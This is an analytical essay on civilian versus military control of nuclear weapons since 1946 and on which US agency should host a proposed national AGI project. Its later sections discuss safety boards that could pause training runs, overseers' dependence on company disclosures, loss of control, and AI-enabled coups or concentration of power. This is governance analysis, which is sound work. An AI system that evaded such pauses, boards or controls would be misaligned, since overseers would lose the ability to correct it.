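Outside scientists could still discuss the hydrogen bomb in general terms, but the AEC could interfere even with that. In the spring of 1950 it objected to an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in Scientific American. The magazine cut several passages, and the AEC had 3,000 printed copies burned. Bethe said the technical information was already public. In 1979 the Department of Energy went further and got a court order to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the bomb worked by a writer who had never had access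 to secret documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after newspapers had printed similar information.

The size of the stockpile stayed secret for much longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) records that the government released the figures for 1946 to 1961 only in 1993, and those for later years in 2010. Hewlett and Duncan, who had to leave the numbers out of their history, warn in its preface that without them readers cannot fully evaluate the debates over how many weapons the country needed. Citizens could not have known during those debates that the country had 18,000 weapons.

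Critics of the AEC had the most success on fallout and private reactors, where secrecy was a weaker barrier. Outside scientists could measure fallout themselves, and after 1954 the licensing of private reactors led to public hearings and lawsuits. On weapons, the public had to depend on the Joint Committee, whose leading members mostly wanted more weapons.

### The end of the Joint Committee

In the 1970s the Joint Committee's enthusiasm for atomic energy became a liability. Environmental groups and many members of Congress worried about reactor accidents, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons to other countries. Some of the committee's members began to share these worries, which weakened it because it had usually won by staying united. Other committees wanted its jurisdiction, and after the AEC's break-up in 1974 it no longer had a single agency to oversee. In 1976 Common Cause, a group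 that campaigns for open government, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

The House took away the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee that summer. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) still required that Congress be kept "fully and currently informed", but the energy secretary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Defense and State now had to inform whichever committees in each house were responsible for the subject. This gave more members of Congress a right to the information, but no committee would again be responsible for all of atomic energy.

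## The same choice made again: space in 1958 and the weapons laboratories since 1976

The United States faced a similar choice over space in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and rival armed services were running the American response. The Navy's Vanguard rocket lost thrust two seconds after launch and exploded (National Park Service, 2023), and the Army put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

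In February 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a civilian space agency. According to NASA, they wanted to build it around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a small civilian body that did aircraft research for the services and industry. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency* describes the meeting on 5 March at which James Killian, his science adviser, brought him the same plan. Eisenhower approved it that day, and the Bureau of the Budget had a bill ready three weeks later.

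Killian and two other officials argued that much of the interest in space was civilian, and that a civilian agency would make a better impression on the public and other countries. DocsTeach's *notes on nasa* adds that Eisenhower and many leading scientists worried about what the Defense Department would do with the programme. But Eisenhower did not object to military control in general. He had been a soldier for most of his life, and in 1958 the military's share of the nuclear stockpile passed half with his approval.

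In 1958 Congress divided space work by purpose. Under a clause that the U.S. Code (2009) preserves, the Defense Department kept weapons, military operations and the research needed for national defence. NASA got the rest, and the president would decide when it was unclear which agency was responsible for a project. In 1946, by contrast, Congress had put civilian and military atomic work into one agency and given the armed services a right to appeal.

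Like the 1946 Act, the 1958 Act set up a liaison committee between the civilians and the military. Both Acts let disputes go to the president, but in 1958 the head of NASA could appeal as well as the Defense Department. According to NASA's account of the Act, Congress also added a council to coordinate space policy at the presidential level. Senator Lyndon Johnson had a large influence on the final bill.

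The liaison committee lasted only until 1965, when a reorganisation plan gave its functions to the president, but the U.S. Code (2021) still included the right of appeal. Much work moved from the military to NASA in the early years. The Army gave up its Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the end of 1958 and Wernher von Braun's rocket team in 1960, while the Defense Department kept its missiles and spy satellites. Rockets were the hardest to divide because the same rocket could carry a warhead or an astronaut. NASA launched its first astronauts on converted missiles, and in the 1970s the Air Force's requirements helped determine the size and shape of the Space Shuttle.

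On the whole, the division between civilian and military space work lasted well. NASA stayed civilian, and the Defense Department never took it over. But this division was easier to maintain than the one made in 1946, because the armed forces could still do what they wanted in space and didn't have to ask a civilian agency for their weapons.

### Who should run the weapons laboratories?

Congress wasn't sure that nuclear weapons work belonged in the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the energy agency that inherited it from the AEC. The 1974 law therefore required a study of whether to move the weapons laboratories and factories to the Defense Department or another agency. ERDA prepared the study with the Defense Department.

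The two agencies treated who should manage the work and who should pay for it as separate questions. For naval reactors, ERDA's options ranged from transferring the work fully to the Defense Department to changing only how it was funded. Both agency heads recommended leaving the weapons programme where it was, and Ford (1976), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Defense-Related Programs*, agreed. A strong argument for leaving it there was that the weapons laboratories also did important energy research.

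Ford also agreed that the Defense Department should start showing Congress how much ERDA was spending on the warhead for each new weapon. Otherwise a new missile could look cheaper than it was, because ERDA paid for the warhead. The secretary of defense was getting warheads without paying for them, which may help explain why he didn't want the laboratories. ERDA wasn't neutral either, since it stood to lose the programme.

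In 1977 President Carter moved the weapons work into the new Department of Energy. Only one member of Congress questioned whether a civilian energy agency should have it.

Congress asked for another review in the defense authorization act for 1985, and President Reagan set up the Blue Ribbon Task Group on Nuclear Weapons Program Management in 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). One of its questions was whether the Defense Department should pay for the Energy Department's weapons work. The group, led by Reagan's former national security adviser William Clark, called for a council of senior officials from both departments, and Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986. The group also suggested a presidential directive defining how both departments would judge the safety of weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Surety Report 1985* (1985). Such a directive would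 have made little sense if the group had wanted to merge the two roles, so it probably meant to keep the division of work and repair it.

**The creation of the NNSA.** In 1999 the laboratories were in trouble over suspected Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) doubted that the Energy Department's employees had a real sense of purpose. For example, the stated mission of the department's Albuquerque office covered national defence, environmental quality, energy, and the transfer and commercialisation of technology. The board proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent one like NASA.

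Congress chose the first option. The *NNSA Implementation Plan*, a House panel's assessment, describes the resulting agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which took over weapons, non-proliferation and naval reactors in 2000. The NNSA was "semi-autonomous", meaning that the energy secretary could give its staff orders but the rest of the department could not. Representative John Dingell of Michigan warned that this arrangement would not solve the management problems and would probably create new ones.

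He seems to have been right. At a 2016 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), members of both parties described overlapping offices, more audits and billion-dollar cost overruns. The worst embarrassment came in July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that held its highly enriched uranium.

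**The Augustine-Mies panel.** After the break-in, Congress set up a panel of 12 under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Deutch (2015), in *SEAB comments on the Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, lists the four arrangements that they compared in 2014:

- keep the NNSA as it was
- make it an independent agency
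- transfer it to the Defense Department
- fold it back into the Energy Department as an Office of Nuclear Security, under a secretary who knew the subject

The panel unanimously chose the last option. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told Congress that no secretary could be expected to give up control of more than 40 percent of the department's budget, especially for work with serious safety and security risks. The secretary also had to certify to the president each year that the weapons were safe and would work. The panel therefore wanted the secretary to set policy and a director with a term of at least six years to carry it out. Augustine added that the recent nuclear negotiations with Iran had shown the value of a close link between the laboratories and the cabinet. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, had taken part in the talks and drawn on the laboratories'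 experts.

These arguments are stronger against an independent agency than against the Defense Department, which has its own cabinet secretary. The panel also criticised the Energy Department as a supplier. According to the Arms Control Association, it found that the NNSA's customers at the Pentagon "lack confidence" in the agency's ability to deliver. Despite this, the panel called a move to the Defense Department clearly inferior.

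Mies thought the deeper problem was cultural. Since the end of the Cold War, nuclear weapons had become "orphans" in both the executive branch and Congress, and about 50 earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions without much effect. He thought Congress had been naive to expect a new agency to fix this by itself. The naval reactors programme is evidence for his view, because it was also part of the NNSA and Augustine described it as enormously successful, while calling most of the rest inefficient and poorly managed.

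The panel's solution depended heavily on having a good secretary. The Energy Department's advisory board liked the main idea but put off approving its letter of support, according to Fletcher and Jacobson (2015) in *After Disagreement, SEAB Delays Approval of NNSA Governance Panel Endorsement*. Some members doubted that anyone could bind future presidents to choose a secretary with nuclear experience. Mac Thornberry, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the plan would bring back the arrangement that had failed before 2000, as the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. Congress left the NNSA semi-autonomous. In a 2020 review, the National Academies found that the agency had taken several steps to improve its management.

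In 2009 a task force of the Stimson Center, an arms control think tank, recommended a new federal agency to run the laboratories, according to Physics Today's *new agency is proposed to run weapons labs* (2009). The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other users would have shared the cost of maintaining them. Under the existing contracts, these users paid for particular projects, while the NNSA had to pay for the buildings and scientific staff from a shrinking budget.

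Officials have since become more worried about speed. Roberts (2025), in *From Stewardship to Transformation*, notes that a 2023 commission on nuclear strategy used the word "urgent" nearly 50 times. If the civilian complex can't produce new warheads in time, the argument for putting the military, its main customer, in charge will get stronger.

### Sagan and Waltz

The reviews were mostly about management. In *More Will Be Worse*, the political scientist Scott Sagan makes a broader claim about what armed forces do with nuclear weapons without civilian checks. He was answering Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, who thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely.

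Waltz and Sagan agree on what has to go right. A country must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, each country's weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack, and nobody must use them by accident or without permission. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, expects governments to manage all this because the consequences of failure are so obvious. Sagan replies that the weapons are in the hands of large organisations rather than governments, and that these organisations follow fixed routines, protect their budgets and tend to learn only after something has failed. Most of his evidence comes from the United States, which he considers a hard test for his theory because its civilian control is unusually strong.

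His first evidence concerns preventive war. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining of the Air Force warned the Joint Chiefs that the country was on a "suicidal path" if it let the Soviet Union build up its forces. In November 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviets had plenty of bombs. Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

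Sagan also finds that the services were slow to adopt weapons that could survive an attack. Navy leaders feared that submarine missiles would take money from their traditional programmes. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force's bombers, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the weapons he wanted, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. Both missile programmes began to make progress only after outsiders intervened, including a committee under Killian.

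On accidents, Sagan describes three incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962:

- The Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test. Nobody had considered what the Soviets might make of it.
- Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher authorities.
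- A radar operator loaded a training tape by mistake, and the air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

The services didn't change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and they repeated some of the risky operations in a 1973 alert.

To explain this, Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make such a system less safe. For example, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was on this mission. A nuclear explosion from one of its bombs would have looked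 like the attack the bomber was there to detect.

Waltz has the stronger argument on outcomes. No country has fought a nuclear war since 1945, and the early nuclear powers kept control of crude arsenals even when relations between them were at their worst. Waltz also denies that soldiers are generally more eager than civilians to use force. Sagan accepts that Waltz may be right about most military interventions, and Sagan's own evidence includes a case from November 1950, when Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all opposed using the bomb in Korea.

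Much of the disagreement is about whether the people who do the work share their country's incentive to be careful. The Montana case suggests that they sometimes don't. The United States had strong reasons to prevent an unauthorised launch, but the officers in Montana wanted to be able to fire quickly, and someone else wanted to avoid blame.

This is good evidence against Waltz's confidence but weaker evidence against military control in particular. Perrow developed his theory from nuclear power plants, chemical works and other civilian systems, and the AEC's SL-1 reactor deteriorated in much the way Sagan would expect. The evidence on preventive war bears more directly on military control, because officers and civilians were answering the same question at the same time. But Eisenhower, the civilian who answered it in 1954, was a former general. He probably saw the problem differently from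 the Joint Chiefs because he would have had to deal with the war's aftermath.

The Air Force later had its own scandals. In 2006 it sent missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, and in 2007 a bomber crew flew six cruise missiles across the country without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I* blamed a serious loss of focus, expertise and discipline. Mies described the civilian side in very similar terms a few years later, so neglect after the Cold War seems to have damaged both.

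### Which reasons depend on nuclear weapons

The Energy Department and its predecessor kept the weapons laboratories after each of these reviews. This is some evidence for civilian control, but the reviews weren't independent tests of it. By 1976 civilians had run the laboratories for almost thirty years, and any transfer would have meant moving contracts, staff and secrets during the Cold War. A reviewer could reasonably have left the laboratories where they were without thinking civilians should run such a programme from the start.

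Several of the reasons would apply to almost any powerful technology. One is that the work has large civilian uses, which a defense department might neglect. This was important in 1946, 1958 and 1976. Another is that a customer and a supplier in different departments have difficulty working together. The military may ask for too much if someone else is paying, and the supplier may deliver late if it has other priorities. Putting both in one department would reduce these problems, but it would also remove the outside engineers who can tell the military that a weapon is unsafe.

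The worry about neglect also recurs, and it applies to military services as well as civilian agencies. An energy department may treat weapons as a sideline, as Congress feared in 1974 and Mies complained in 2016. A military service can also neglect anything that competes with its favourite equipment, as the Navy and the Air Force did with long-range missiles.

Other reasons are specific to nuclear weapons. Truman's argument for civilian custody was about a weapon that could kill a city's population and that a president might never want to use. Sagan still makes a version of this argument, and would like the United States and Russia to have civilian organisations keep warheads apart from their missiles. The argument depends on being able to lock up the dangerous part separately. The energy secretary's yearly certification is also specific to nuclear weapons. It dates from the 1990s, when the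 United States had stopped test explosions and the president needed another way to know whether warheads worked.

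## Who should run a national AGI project: the proposals since 2024

People who call for a national AGI project usually explain at length why the United States needs one, but many never say which department should run it. In the best-known call, from November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies to pursue a new Manhattan Project, but it did not name a host agency. The defense secretary would give the project the highest priority rating in federal procurement, so suppliers would have to fill its orders before anyone else's.

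Such a rating, issued under the Defense Production Act, would put the project first in line for chips and power equipment, whoever ran it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the Act mostly works by making companies complete government orders first, and gives officials less scope to direct them in other ways. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a stronger reading, in which the president could control the supply of chips so tightly that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, but adds that this reading is open to dispute. Under either reading, the defense department could gain considerable influence over AI companies without hosting the project.

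### Defense as host or helper

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularized the idea of a government AGI project that June. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that one would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The defense department would deal with it roughly as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought researchers probably wouldn't become military employees, but he did not rule it out. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project.

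His main reason for government control was the chain of command. He thought no chief executive should command what might be the world's most powerful weapon, and that the AI companies' own governance had collapsed the first time anyone tested it. The government has courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have worked for a long time.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, doubt that the same checks would hold. They warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project for four years might have more power than any leader in history. One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes supports them. He writes that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A general or cabinet secretary in charge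 of the same system could do the same. An officer's refusal to obey an illegal order is a check only if the order needs an officer to carry it out. Aschenbrenner could answer that no other institution has a better record, but he also admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the project's checks and balances would be.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes the most military design. It calls for a large AI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. A general would lead the project, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. The memo argues that a base would speed up permits, that military engineers could build fast, and that the government would have AGI nearby. It also recommends running several other national projects in parallel.

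The memo's model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which a general managed operations while companies developed Covid vaccines. Only the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian regulator outside the programme, could approve those vaccines. The memo would also have a general manage operations, but it includes no equivalent regulator. It lists many measures against theft and calls for options to destroy or disrupt hostile AGI systems abroad, but it does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether the American system is safe to train or use.

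Kwon, who directs strategic operations at Army headquarters, and Jensen ask for much less. In their CSIS essay, the Army would mostly build, guard and train:

- Reserve and National Guard units could help for short periods with the construction of data centres and power plants.
- Teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists would help companies understand how foreign spies and hackers might get in.
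- The Army would train soldiers in AI and in the trades that data centres need, such as welding and wiring.

Under Kwon and Jensen's proposal, companies would keep making the models. They think AI depends more on a wide network of firms than on secluded scientists, so they don't want another Los Alamos.

It isn't obvious that the builders need this help, since Kwon and Jensen's own example of rapid construction is xAI, a private company, building around Memphis. The offer of security is more useful, but it would involve military intelligence teams in the affairs of American companies. Kwon and Jensen answer that the teams would work through civilian agencies and keep the existing legal protections for Americans. Nothing in their plan requires the defense department to host the project, and the Army could do all of this for an energy department or a new commission.

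### The Energy Department

Poneman, the former deputy energy secretary, does not want to copy the Manhattan Project, because private companies now have most of the money and intellectual property in AI. But he points out that the Energy Department inherited the project's system, in which contractors do the work and federal officials supervise them. It has over 95,000 contractors at its laboratories and some 14,000 officials who supervise them, "at least theoretically".

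He gives practical reasons for using these laboratories. In 2024 they had three of the world's fastest supercomputers. They can help competing companies while protecting each one's secrets, as Idaho National Laboratory does for firms designing new reactors. The department also has decades of practice at keeping nuclear secrets, and it knows about electricity, which he thought might limit AI more than anything else.

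The best objection, which Poneman raises himself, is that the laboratories are slow. They have traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD were promising new AI chips every year. He answers that the laboratories will have to adopt what the private sector invents. He also says that the department's model "maximizes" the protection of sensitive information, but the three protesters reached Y-12's uranium building in 2012, while he was deputy secretary. The department's security record is not as good as he implies, though AI companies may well be easier targets.

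Harris and Harris also favour the Energy Department. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project, and concluded that if a single department oversaw it, that would probably have to be Energy. The department has experience with infrastructure, security, supercomputers and non-proliferation, and it can sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the CIA would support it.

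However, most of the specialists they interviewed did not think the government could run frontier AI work from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore leave management to a partnership with the companies. The department would supervise, looking closely at only a few things, such as security and whether the AI was under control. Funding is another reason for a partnership. The big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris would let investors keep earning returns on any models the project could sell safely, while the government paid for security, control and oversight.

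A supervisor of this kind depends on what the companies choose to reveal. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some AI companies filter the information they give to officials. Harris and Harris propose giving the overseers direct access to researchers, protecting whistleblowers and imposing a duty to report problems. These measures would help, but the overseers would still need enough expertise to know what to ask.

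Their project would also be less civilian than its civilian host suggests. They argue that to succeed it would need offensive operations from the first day, including efforts to disrupt Chinese AI projects. In 1947 soldiers guarded the AEC's bombs, but the AEC did not attack Soviet laboratories. A civilian energy secretary would have trouble supervising operations that intelligence officers and Cyber Command understood far better.

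The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, by the student Benson Pham, instead proposes an industry-led consortium that would get computing power through the Energy Department's laboratories, with the defense department overseeing it. Pham's model is SEMATECH, a consortium from the 1980s in which 14 chip companies split a $200 million annual budget evenly with the defense department and set the research agenda. He takes seriously the danger that companies would turn such a programme to their own benefit, and proposes competitive contracts, independent audits and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue. But he also gives the companies a majority on the governing board, which makes the danger worse.

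### Who could stop the project

Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt if its AI proves too hard to control, but they leave open how many people should have to agree to a major decision. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse goes into much more detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make a centralised project safer.

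She would put a civilian-led board of technical experts above the project. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid each larger training run and each important new use of a model inside the project. Before each step, the technical staff would have to present evidence that it was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Any member of the technical staff could briefly pause a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume after a safety pause.

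Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a civilian-led board even though AGI would have great military value, and cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent. She writes that people inside the Manhattan Project recognised that atomic energy would have wide civilian uses and should not be under military control, and that the same should apply to AGI. The precedent is weaker than she suggests. The committee could only advise, as she acknowledges, and it supervised the drafting of the War Department's bill, which scientists attacked for allowing military officers to help run atomic energy.

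Hastings-Woodhouse's other model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, fits better. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to the board, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The department has to answer the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would make her proposed board's decisions binding, more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

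The board would find it hard to separate safety from strategy. She wants it to judge only whether a step is technically safe and to leave questions about rivals and diplomacy to others. But the amount of risk people will accept depends partly on how far ahead they think China is, and she concedes there is no sharp line. Choosing the members would also be hard. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so she would look to organisations that specialise in AI safety. Supporters of a faster project would probably complain that this fills the board with people who are already worried.

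### Apollo, allies or no national project

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, answer the congressional commission directly by proposing a national effort modelled on the Apollo programme. They prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project because it was public and civilian-led. Martell writes as a former insider, having been the defense department's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

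They argue that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and that a secret military project is the surest way to make them suspicious of AI. Secrecy would also concentrate power in a few hands, and it might start a race that the United States could lose, because China is very good at building power stations and other huge projects. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology than a "wonder weapon" that wins as soon as it exists, so the country that uses it best in schools, hospitals and businesses will gain the most.

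An AI model, unlike a moon rocket, can be stolen by copying a file. Aschenbrenner thinks that without strict secrecy China would take the finished model. Chessen and Martell reply that knowledge about AI has already spread too far to be contained. This is a good answer for general methods but a weaker one for a particular model's weights, which they also want to protect from theft. They don't say which agency would hold those weights, or whether the government would train the model at all. Much of their programme is about spreading AI through the economy, so it could go ahead alongside a secret project run by someone else.

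Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, allied governments and private companies would share the cost of very large training runs. Allies would also contribute things the United States lacks, such as the Dutch company ASML's part in the chip supply chain and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The American government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others, but partners who disliked its decisions could leave. Belfield ranks this arrangement against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties.

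| What Belfield ranks | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy; safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race; keeping the peace; preventing misuse by the owner | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

If all seven properties counted equally, with one point for first place, two for second and three for third, the allied project would have the lowest and therefore best score, 10, and the private and national projects would tie at 16. But the properties are not equally important, and some of them overlap. Feasibility could outweigh the rest, because an allied project is useless if it never happens. Belfield responds to this problem by proposing a small pilot that would expand if it worked. The rankings are judgements, and they don't distinguish between a national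 project under the defense department and one under a civilian agency.

Some writers reject a national project altogether. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even a government stake in AI companies would make officials choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks competition discovers good ideas better than officials do, and he would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This argument is strong for ordinary products but less convincing on espionage, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals its model. Thierer could answer that security rules for private companies would address the risk of theft without public ownership.

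Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies from their owners without paying them. He objects to the industry's growing place in the security state, so he would presumably also dislike having a defense department host the project, but his argument is about ownership.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object to any national race to AGI, whoever runs it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low-risk for misuse. Belfield thinks a national project is the worst of the three on misuse, but the disagreement is mostly about how they define the term. Barnett and Scher mean misuse by terrorists and other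 rogue actors, which a tightly secured project would prevent. Belfield means misuse by whoever owns the AI, which Barnett and Scher count under authoritarian rule.

The research organisation RAND would put off the choice. Its strategy, as Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, is for the government to spend money now to keep its options open, for example on tools for understanding frontier systems, regulatory expertise and crisis plans. Delay today leaves private companies in charge of AI, whereas in 1945 it left the Army in charge of atomic energy.

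### Who names a host and who cites 1946

| Proposal | Host agency | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission's recommendation | None named | Manhattan Project |
| Situational Awareness | None named; a joint venture that works with the defense department | Manhattan Project, defense contractors |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | A general on a military base, under the White House | Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed |
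| CSIS | None named; the Army helps | Manhattan Project |
| Poneman | Energy Department in a leading technical role | National laboratories, atomic energy laws |
| Harris and Harris | Energy Department, if one department oversees it | Nuclear chain of command |
| Hamiltonian Journal | Industry consortium, with defense oversight | SEMATECH, wartime production |
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Left open, under a civilian-led board | Interim Committee, nuclear safety boards |
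| Chessen and Martell | None named; civilian-led | Apollo |

Poneman cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but only to show how long the Energy Department and its predecessors have kept secrets. His model law is the 1954 Act. The commentary in The National Interest, which calls for clear central rules that encourage commercial development, uses the same model. Both therefore rely on a law passed after Congress had settled who would be in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closer by discussing the Interim Committee, but that was a year before the 1946 Act.

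The people who most freely compare a national AGI project to the Manhattan Project have mostly ignored the debate over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy. Aschenbrenner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, Kwon and Jensen, and Chessen and Martell all discuss the Manhattan Project without mentioning the 1946 Act. Harris and Harris ask which department should own a national AGI project, and answer without referring to the earlier debate.

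### What difference a defense department would make

Security is the best argument for having a defense department run the project. Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris doubt that private companies can keep out Chinese intelligence on their own, and Belfield ranks a national project first for security. The National Security Agency and Cyber Command already belong to the defense department, but they can also protect a project that another department runs, as Harris and Harris propose. The military's own security record is also mixed. In 2007, a bomber crew unknowingly carried nuclear missiles across the country.

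A defense department running the project would have a single chain of command, an advantage it could not provide to a project hosted elsewhere. General Nichols made this argument about the bomb in 1948, when he warned against "two masters". Aschenbrenner imagines a case where it might matter. The project's safety tests look ambiguous, and its leaders are considering a three-month delay, when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A defense department could weigh the test results and the intelligence together and decide quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would split that work between a board that judged the tests and other officials who assessed the threat from China.

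**Speed** depends less on the host than these plans suggest, because most of them have companies build the models. The host would mainly affect land, permits, purchasing and hiring. A military base might make construction quicker, and the defense department is used to placing very large orders. Hiring could be harder for a military host. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and think government clearances take far too long. Scientists at Los Alamos also objected to becoming officers. But the Energy Department also requires clearances for secret work, so a civilian host would only partly avoid the hiring problem.

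**Safety incentives** are a reason to worry about the quick decision in Aschenbrenner's example. A central project would remove the commercial race between American companies, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one standard for when to pause. The race with China would remain, and officials in a department that exists to win wars would feel strong pressure from it. The same officials would want the AI, judge whether it was safe and receive the intelligence reports that made delay look dangerous. An energy department with orders to beat China would have a similar problem, as the AEC did when it both promoted and regulated reactors. A separate board with binding powers would probably do more for safety than a change of department, and it could oversee either a defense or a civilian project.

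The risk of concentrating power is a stronger argument against putting the project in the Defense Department. The department already commands the armed forces, and AGI might make it less dependent on the cooperation of its own people. A separate agency would at least keep control of AGI apart from control of the armed forces. But the president would normally choose the heads of both, so neither arrangement would do much to restrain a president.

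Harris and Harris hope that something like the nuclear chain of command would stop any one person from using the AI unchecked. American nuclear weapons are a strange model for this because, as Gibbons points out, the president alone can decide to launch them, and some members of Congress want to limit that power. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, and she applies that warning to the heads of AI companies too. Technical control is also harder with AI. Harris and Harris note that the people who operate nuclear weapons have only a few choices, such as where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI can type almost any instruction. A coded lock could confirm that the user had permission, but the project would also need a way to check the user's instructions.

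**Foreign reaction** probably depends more on what the project does than on who hosts it. Chessen and Martell think a peaceful, scientific framing would lower the risk of conflict with China, and it might if the project really were open. But the experts Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide a project that used so much electricity, so China would know about it from the start and try to find out what it was for. A general in charge and a plan for attacking foreign AGI systems would confirm China's worst suspicions. Putting a civilian secretary in charge instead would do little to reassure China if Cyber Command were using the project's models against Chinese laboratories.

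## How Washington divides authority over frontier AI, November 2025 to December 2026

As of December 2026, the United States has not announced a national project to build AGI. Private companies own and train the frontier models and decide when to release them. The government buys these models, tests some of them and sometimes gives the companies orders.

Some writers want the government to take over AI companies. Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets rejected them, but investors showed little sign of doing so in September 2026. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Ackerman would confiscate the companies whether or not the markets rejected them.

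President Trump has mostly promised to leave AI companies alone. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect them from differing state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But his administration has also used considerable power over them, and several departments share that power.

### The Energy Department

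The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the government has to a national AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the energy secretary in charge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* describes a platform that will join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. The Department of Energy will use it to run robotic laboratories and to train scientific foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. In this "closed-loop" platform, a model suggests an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results inform the model's next suggestion.

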